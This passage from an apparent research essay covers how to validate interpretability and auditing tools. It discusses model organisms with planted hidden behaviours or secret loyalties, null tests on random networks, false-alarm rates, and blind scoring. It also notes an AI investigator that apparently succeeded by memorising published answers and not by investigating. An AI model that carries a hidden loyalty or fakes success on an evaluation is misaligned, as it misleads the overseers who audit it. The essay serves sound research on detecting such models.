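The evidence on readable traces suggests that planted behaviours are too easy to find, while the results on damage suggest that they are too hard for some tools to detect. Both problems can occur in the same model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a June 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, describes AuditBench models that had lost some of their ability to follow instructions. One, based on Qwen3 14B, used its reasoning format correctly only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. Yet 15 per cent of replies from the Qwen models trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4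 or its fictional developer, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI.

One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had used the Llama models for their main results. Another commenter thought the evidence of damage was weak but agreed that the behaviours were too obvious for testing auditors. Independent researchers reported that a tool exploiting the leaked text let an auditor find AuditBench's behaviours 73 per cent of the time.

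Damage and traces can also occur separately. Pando's car models had damaged chat ability and almost no readable trace. The OLMo organisms trained on documents about cakes kept at least 96 per cent of their chat score, yet nearly a quarter of the words from their activation differences concerned the planted facts.

Which problem matters depends on the tool. Tools that subtract the original model benefit from any consistent trace, as do black-box tools that prompt for leaked text. The logit lens on a single model gets less help from the trace and may need the model's ordinary vocabulary intact. The evidence doesn't yet show which problem matters for SAEs and the Jacobian lens.

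This also complicates tests designed to be hard. *Three types of model organism* classifies AuditBench as a set of worst cases, meant to be harder than the real problem so that a tool that succeeds on them can be trusted elsewhere, which reverses the lower-bound argument. But a document-trained model that mentions PRISM-4 unprompted is an easy case for text completion, and the damage to the model may make it a hard case for another tool. We therefore can't infer from one label for a whole benchmark whether success or failure on it will transfer.

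An experiment could separate the two effects by changing only one of them. Researchers could further train Pando's retrained models on an unrelated task, such as answering every general question in one word, until their chat scores fell to the level of the old models. They would keep only the models that still followed their rules. If the logit lens then performed worse, damage would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the original correlation probably came from how preference training stores a rule. For tools that subtract a comparison model, that model would need the same damage but no rule, or the damage would appear in the difference.

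To test whether a tool depends on traces, researchers could take the cake organisms, remove the part of their activations that differs consistently from the original model's, and check that the false beliefs remain and the chat scores hold. If the tool then stopped working, it would have depended on the trace. Varying *q* in the merging formula would not answer either question, because it weakens the behaviour, the trace and the damage together.

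### When to blame the method

A failure counts against a method when the answer is present in the model, the test can detect success, and the method has what it needs to work. Pando meets the first condition, because gradients identify the relevant fields. It meets the second less well for complicated rules. At depth four, the agent's accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent whichever tool it used, so failure there is weak evidence against a tool.

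The verdicts differ on the third condition. The logit lens may have failed on Pando because the way Zhong and colleagues planted the rules damaged the models. Until somebody damages models on purpose and tests the lens again, the result is as much a reason to doubt the test as to doubt the lens. The failure is still a warning for anyone auditing a model that a customer has fine-tuned narrowly, since that model may be damaged in the same way.

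Damage to the model is a less convincing explanation for the failures of SAEs. They also miss planted features in synthetic data, where there is no language model to damage, and their results on Pando had no reliable relation to the models' recovery. But Pando used SAEs trained on the original Gemma, which had never learned the rules. Their failure on Pando is good evidence that such SAEs, with their standard descriptions, do not reveal how a fine-tuned model makes a new decision, but much weaker evidence about behaviours the model already had when the SAE was trained.

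## What stronger validation would require

When researchers ran fMRI cluster tests on scans with no task to detect, they found that the tests could produce too many false positives. Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check more easily, because an untrained network takes seconds to make. But this check catches only some mistakes, and finding the rest requires clean models, varied planting methods, natural cases, blind scoring or new interventions, all of which take more work.

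### Sparse autoencoders that can't fully learn

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each direction is, and a decoder, which stores the directions. To find out whether the usual scores reward learning, Korznikov and colleagues handicapped one part or the other:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights settle in advance what tends to activate each direction. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
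- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the handicapped SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. They got 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without changing others. But each comparison uses whichever handicapped version scored best on that metric. The results for one architecture, BatchTopK, look less alarming.

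| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder did almost as well as the full SAE at probing but much worse at editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used a shuffled SAE to show that probing can't detect wrong directions, which would explain the difference. A near-match on probing is therefore stronger evidence against the metric than against the SAE.

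Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the full SAE at editing, and it is a weak null because it can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can also have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.681, still not far below the full SAE's, so the weakness of the null doesn't explain the whole result.

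They repeated the comparison on three layers in two models, with three training runs each. The full SAE scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong. However, the editing test had little power on layer 19 of Gemma, where every SAE, full or handicapped, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

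Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that reading. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train all three baselines and compare them with it on each score. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so three runs of each baseline would add about 108 GPU-hours.

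### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also keep the method fixed and randomise the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. On the largest model, automated interpretability scores were about as high for the random copies as for the trained network. In a control where every word got a new random embedding each time it appeared, the scores were little better than guessing.

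This doesn't mean that the descriptions were false. A random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose the input is **x** = D**z**, where **z** lists which features are active and D holds their directions. A layer of random weights W turns it into

W**x** = (WD)**z**

The same features are active at the same times, but in new directions. An SAE could therefore find a direction in a random network that responds to the word "Paris", but this would not show that the network had learned it. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether random networks only preserve such structure or also add to it.

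Heap and colleagues also found that the trained and random networks differed in how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, while in the random ones most directions responded to one or a few words. The SAEs had learned different things from the trained and random networks, but the standard score didn't reflect this. The gap in the standard score was also wider for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs did considerably better on a trained chess network than on a random one.

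*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. The researcher runs the same method on the real network and on B randomised ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Probes for the location of places reached a fit (R²) of about 0.45 using Pythia-160m's word embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the fit to about 0.38. Trained layers kept it higher, and the final trained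 layers were clearly better than the random ones.

The location test randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so it measured what the layers add. Randomising everything would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned about places. Researchers therefore need to say which null they used and why.

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. Testing 12 layers and dividing the threshold by 12 raises the minimum to 239 networks. Other nulls, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take no more compute than a single run of the model.

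Some methods do well on null tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations. Its procedure found none of 175 features in untrained versions of two models. It found 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B, probably because of similarities between word embeddings.

### Checking that the null works

A null can be so hard to beat that even a real effect fails the test. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a direction lies within the part of a model's activations that represents moral content, on a scale from 0 to 1. The null used random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59 per cent of that variation, so nearly all the random directions lined up with it. A direction had to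 score above 0.92 to beat 95 per cent of them, compared with 0.26 in a model from the OLMo family.

Rescaling the dimensions is the recommended fix for Qwen, but it didn't fix another test on OLMo. Directions already known to concern morality scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the position that determines whether OLMo refuses a request, below the null's threshold of 0.557. Because the test missed these known directions, a low score for any other direction there would have been uninformative.

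A null test needs a positive control, a case where the method ought to succeed. Reblitz-Richardson recommends using several controls of different strengths and calculating beforehand whether the experiment could detect an effect of the expected size. The evidence comes from one research programme on four models, but positive controls are ordinary good practice in laboratory science.

### Counting false alarms

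A benchmark that contains only models with planted behaviors can't measure how often a tool wrongly flags a model without one. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues count one right guess in ten as a success, so the nine wrong guesses don't lower the score.

Suppose a tool flags 36 of 40 models with a planted fault and 12 of 40 clean ones. On the planted models alone, it looks excellent, with a detection rate of 90 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of real models have the fault and that both rates transfer. Out of 1,000 real models, we would expect:

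| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fault | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doesn't have it | 285 | 665 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 330 flags are right, or about 14 per cent. In general,

share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* ÷ ( *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f* )

where *b* is the share of models with the fault, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The tool could still be useful for screening, since fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged models have the fault. But a laboratory that treated every flag as a discovery would usually be wrong.

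A rival method that flagged only 28 of the 40 planted models and 1 of the 40 clean ones would score worse on the planted models, but about 60 per cent of its flags would be right.

Stronger validation would mainly require more clean models, meaning models with nothing planted in them. If a tool raises no false alarms on 40 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If 5 per cent of the models it checked had the problem and it detected 90 per cent of those, about 60 per cent of its flags would then be wrong. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

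Researchers should fine-tune the clean models too, using the same recipes but harmless data. Otherwise a tool could score well on the benchmark just by detecting fine-tuning. Researchers also have to investigate some of the alarms a tool raises on clean models, in case the faults are real.

### Several recipes at the same strength

Fine-tuning 300 clean models with a single recipe would measure the false-alarm rate only for that recipe. Detection rates also depend on the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles did far worse on organisms from integrated training than on the average organism. Forty models made with one recipe are therefore, in effect, a single example of how a model can acquire a behaviour.

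A benchmark should report a tool's result for each recipe used to plant behaviours, as well as the average. For example, one tool might find 95, 90 and 10 per cent of the behaviours planted with three recipes, while another finds 60, 55 and 50 per cent. The first has the higher average, 65 per cent to 55. But someone who doesn't know which recipe best resembles natural training may prefer the second, because its lowest result is 50 per cent rather than 10.

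The comparison is fair only if each recipe produces the behaviour at about the same rate and does little damage to the model's other abilities. This takes repeated training and checking, and integrated training also requires the developer's original data.

Differences between recipes also have to exceed the differences between repeated runs of one recipe. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses repeated runs as the null when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. It warns against using a null from another recipe, because some training methods may vary more from run to run than others.

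### Natural cases with independent answers

Even a wide range of recipes may leave out the way a real model acquires a behaviour. Benchmarks can address this by also including natural cases, such as the censored Qwen3 models, for which the correct answers come from a separate source.

Biology allows stronger validation because experiments on cells can supply the ground truth. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of a gene, sometimes from far away. Biologists can find out which gene an enhancer controls by silencing the enhancer with a technique called CRISPRi and seeing which gene becomes less active. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) uses a benchmark of such experiments to check what researchers can read from ChromFound, a model trained on single-cell data. The table shows how well several scores separate real enhancer-gene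 links from false ones (AUROC), first over all pairs and then after controlling for the distance between enhancer and gene.

| Score | All pairs | Distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ChromFound's internal representations | 0.868 | 0.533 |
| Distance alone | 0.877 | 0.524 |
| Chromatin activity, measured directly | 0.782 | 0.798 |

The model's representations seemed to contain detailed knowledge of gene regulation, but nearly all of their success came from enhancers' tendency to control nearby genes. The last row shows that it was still possible to pass the matched test. Comparing the scores required the experiments on cells, and the result would have been misleading without the distance control.

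*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) includes both a planted and a natural test. For the planted test, the researchers generated artificial attention scores by adding noise to a known gene regulatory network. Such a test can show whether an analysis recovers a network that is present in the attention scores, but not whether real attention scores contain one. On real data, two further models performed close to chance at recovering regulatory networks, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53.

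These answers are about cells, but an interpretability method is supposed to describe the model. A model may have learned something false about cells, and a method that reported it faithfully would be scored as wrong. Hu and colleagues similarly say that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world. We most need natural cases where the answer concerns the model, such as flattery that researchers have traced to particular training examples.

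Using published circuit analyses as the answer key may take less work, but those analyses depend on the methods under test. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an AI agent's explanations with those in earlier papers on six circuits. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia-160m as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42 per cent of cases. Scoring against the published label would therefore have penalized an agent for giving a more accurate description.

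### Blind scoring against simple baselines

The agent in that study used Claude Opus 4.1, which showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues. A second system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and designed no experiments, did about as well. Agreement with the published papers was therefore weak evidence that the agent had investigated the circuits.

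The scoring made guessing even easier. A judge matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human explanations for the same circuit. One circuit had only two groups of components, so a random match would be right about half the time.

In blind scoring, neither the investigator nor anyone interpreting a tool's output should know the answer or have a short list to choose from. This would have exposed the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench sooner. But an AI investigator trained after a benchmark is published may have read the answers, so researchers need to plant new behaviours and keep them secret until the test is over.

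The test also needs a fair baseline. For a white-box tool, that means an equally capable investigator who has the same time and number of guesses but sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues got their best results with black-box tools. Sometimes the right baseline is even simpler, such as the distance between an enhancer and a gene, which requires no model. A tool that only matches its baseline may still be correct, but the test gives no reason to use it instead of the baseline.

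### Predicting new interventions

An explanation can pass a null test and still be wrong about what a feature does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of SAEs trained on two Pythia models. The researchers labelled each feature with the next word most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common as usual. As a null test, they applied this rule to 16 fake features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, and it rejected all of them.

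They then took the most strongly associated features and removed each one's contribution while the model read new text. If a feature helps the model predict "Paris", removing it should harm predictions of "Paris" more than other predictions:

S = (extra error where the word comes next − extra error elsewhere) ÷ standard error of the difference

A label counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and predictions of the word got worse. Of 405 features, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about equally active. The labels therefore contained real information, but more than half lacked support from the intervention. The pass rate ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across layers.

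A failure here doesn't prove a label wrong, because another feature may take over when researchers remove the first. This can happen in a network with two components that each suffice alone. In an example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops the bird from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. Temporary silencing also disturbs other regions, so it doesn't show what the silenced region does by itself.

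Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. For a model that promotes Italian food, a researcher might predict that removing a direction will cut recommendations of Italian restaurants from 30 per cent to below 10 and change those of French restaurants by no more than two points. If recommendations of all restaurants fall, the direction does something more general than promote Italian food.

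The researcher should write down these thresholds before running the experiment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim which misses a threshold fixed in advance "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The paper credits its thresholds with several discoveries, including that attribution patching's estimates correlated negatively with measured effects near the end of training. The extra work is mostly planning, because a badly chosen threshold can lead researchers to reject a good explanation. A small pilot study on other models can help set the threshold.

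### One protocol

Suppose researchers want to validate a tool that is supposed to detect secret loyalties in language models and explain how those loyalties work. They first write down the question, the scoring rule, the number of models and the result that would count as failure. They then carry out the steps below, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Step | What the researchers do | What a pass would justify saying |
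|---|---|---|
| Null tests | Run the tool on randomised networks, with positive controls to show that the test can succeed | The tool's output depends on something the network learned |
| Planted models | Plant several loyalties with several recipes, match their strength, check for damage and report every recipe | The tool finds planted loyalties of these kinds at the stated rates |
| Clean models | Apply the same recipes with harmless data and count the flags | If the rates transfer, a flag is right this often for a given share of disloyal models |
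| Blind comparison | Give equal resources to investigators with and without the tool, none of whom know the answers | The tool adds something to black-box testing on these models |
| Natural cases | Repeat the blind comparison on loyalties that nobody planted, with answers from training records or another independent source | The tool also works on naturally acquired loyalties like these |
| New interventions | Predict the effects of interventions that played no part in forming the explanation, then run them | The explanation is right about these effects, though another explanation may predict them equally well |

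Few studies need every step. A laboratory choosing between two auditing tools for fine-tuned models could stop after the blind comparison. One that wants to release a model because the tool found nothing also needs to test the tool on natural cases at least as subtle as the loyalties the laboratory is worried about. The intervention step matters most for removing a loyalty by editing the model, since a tool can detect the loyalty correctly but locate it in the wrong part of the network.
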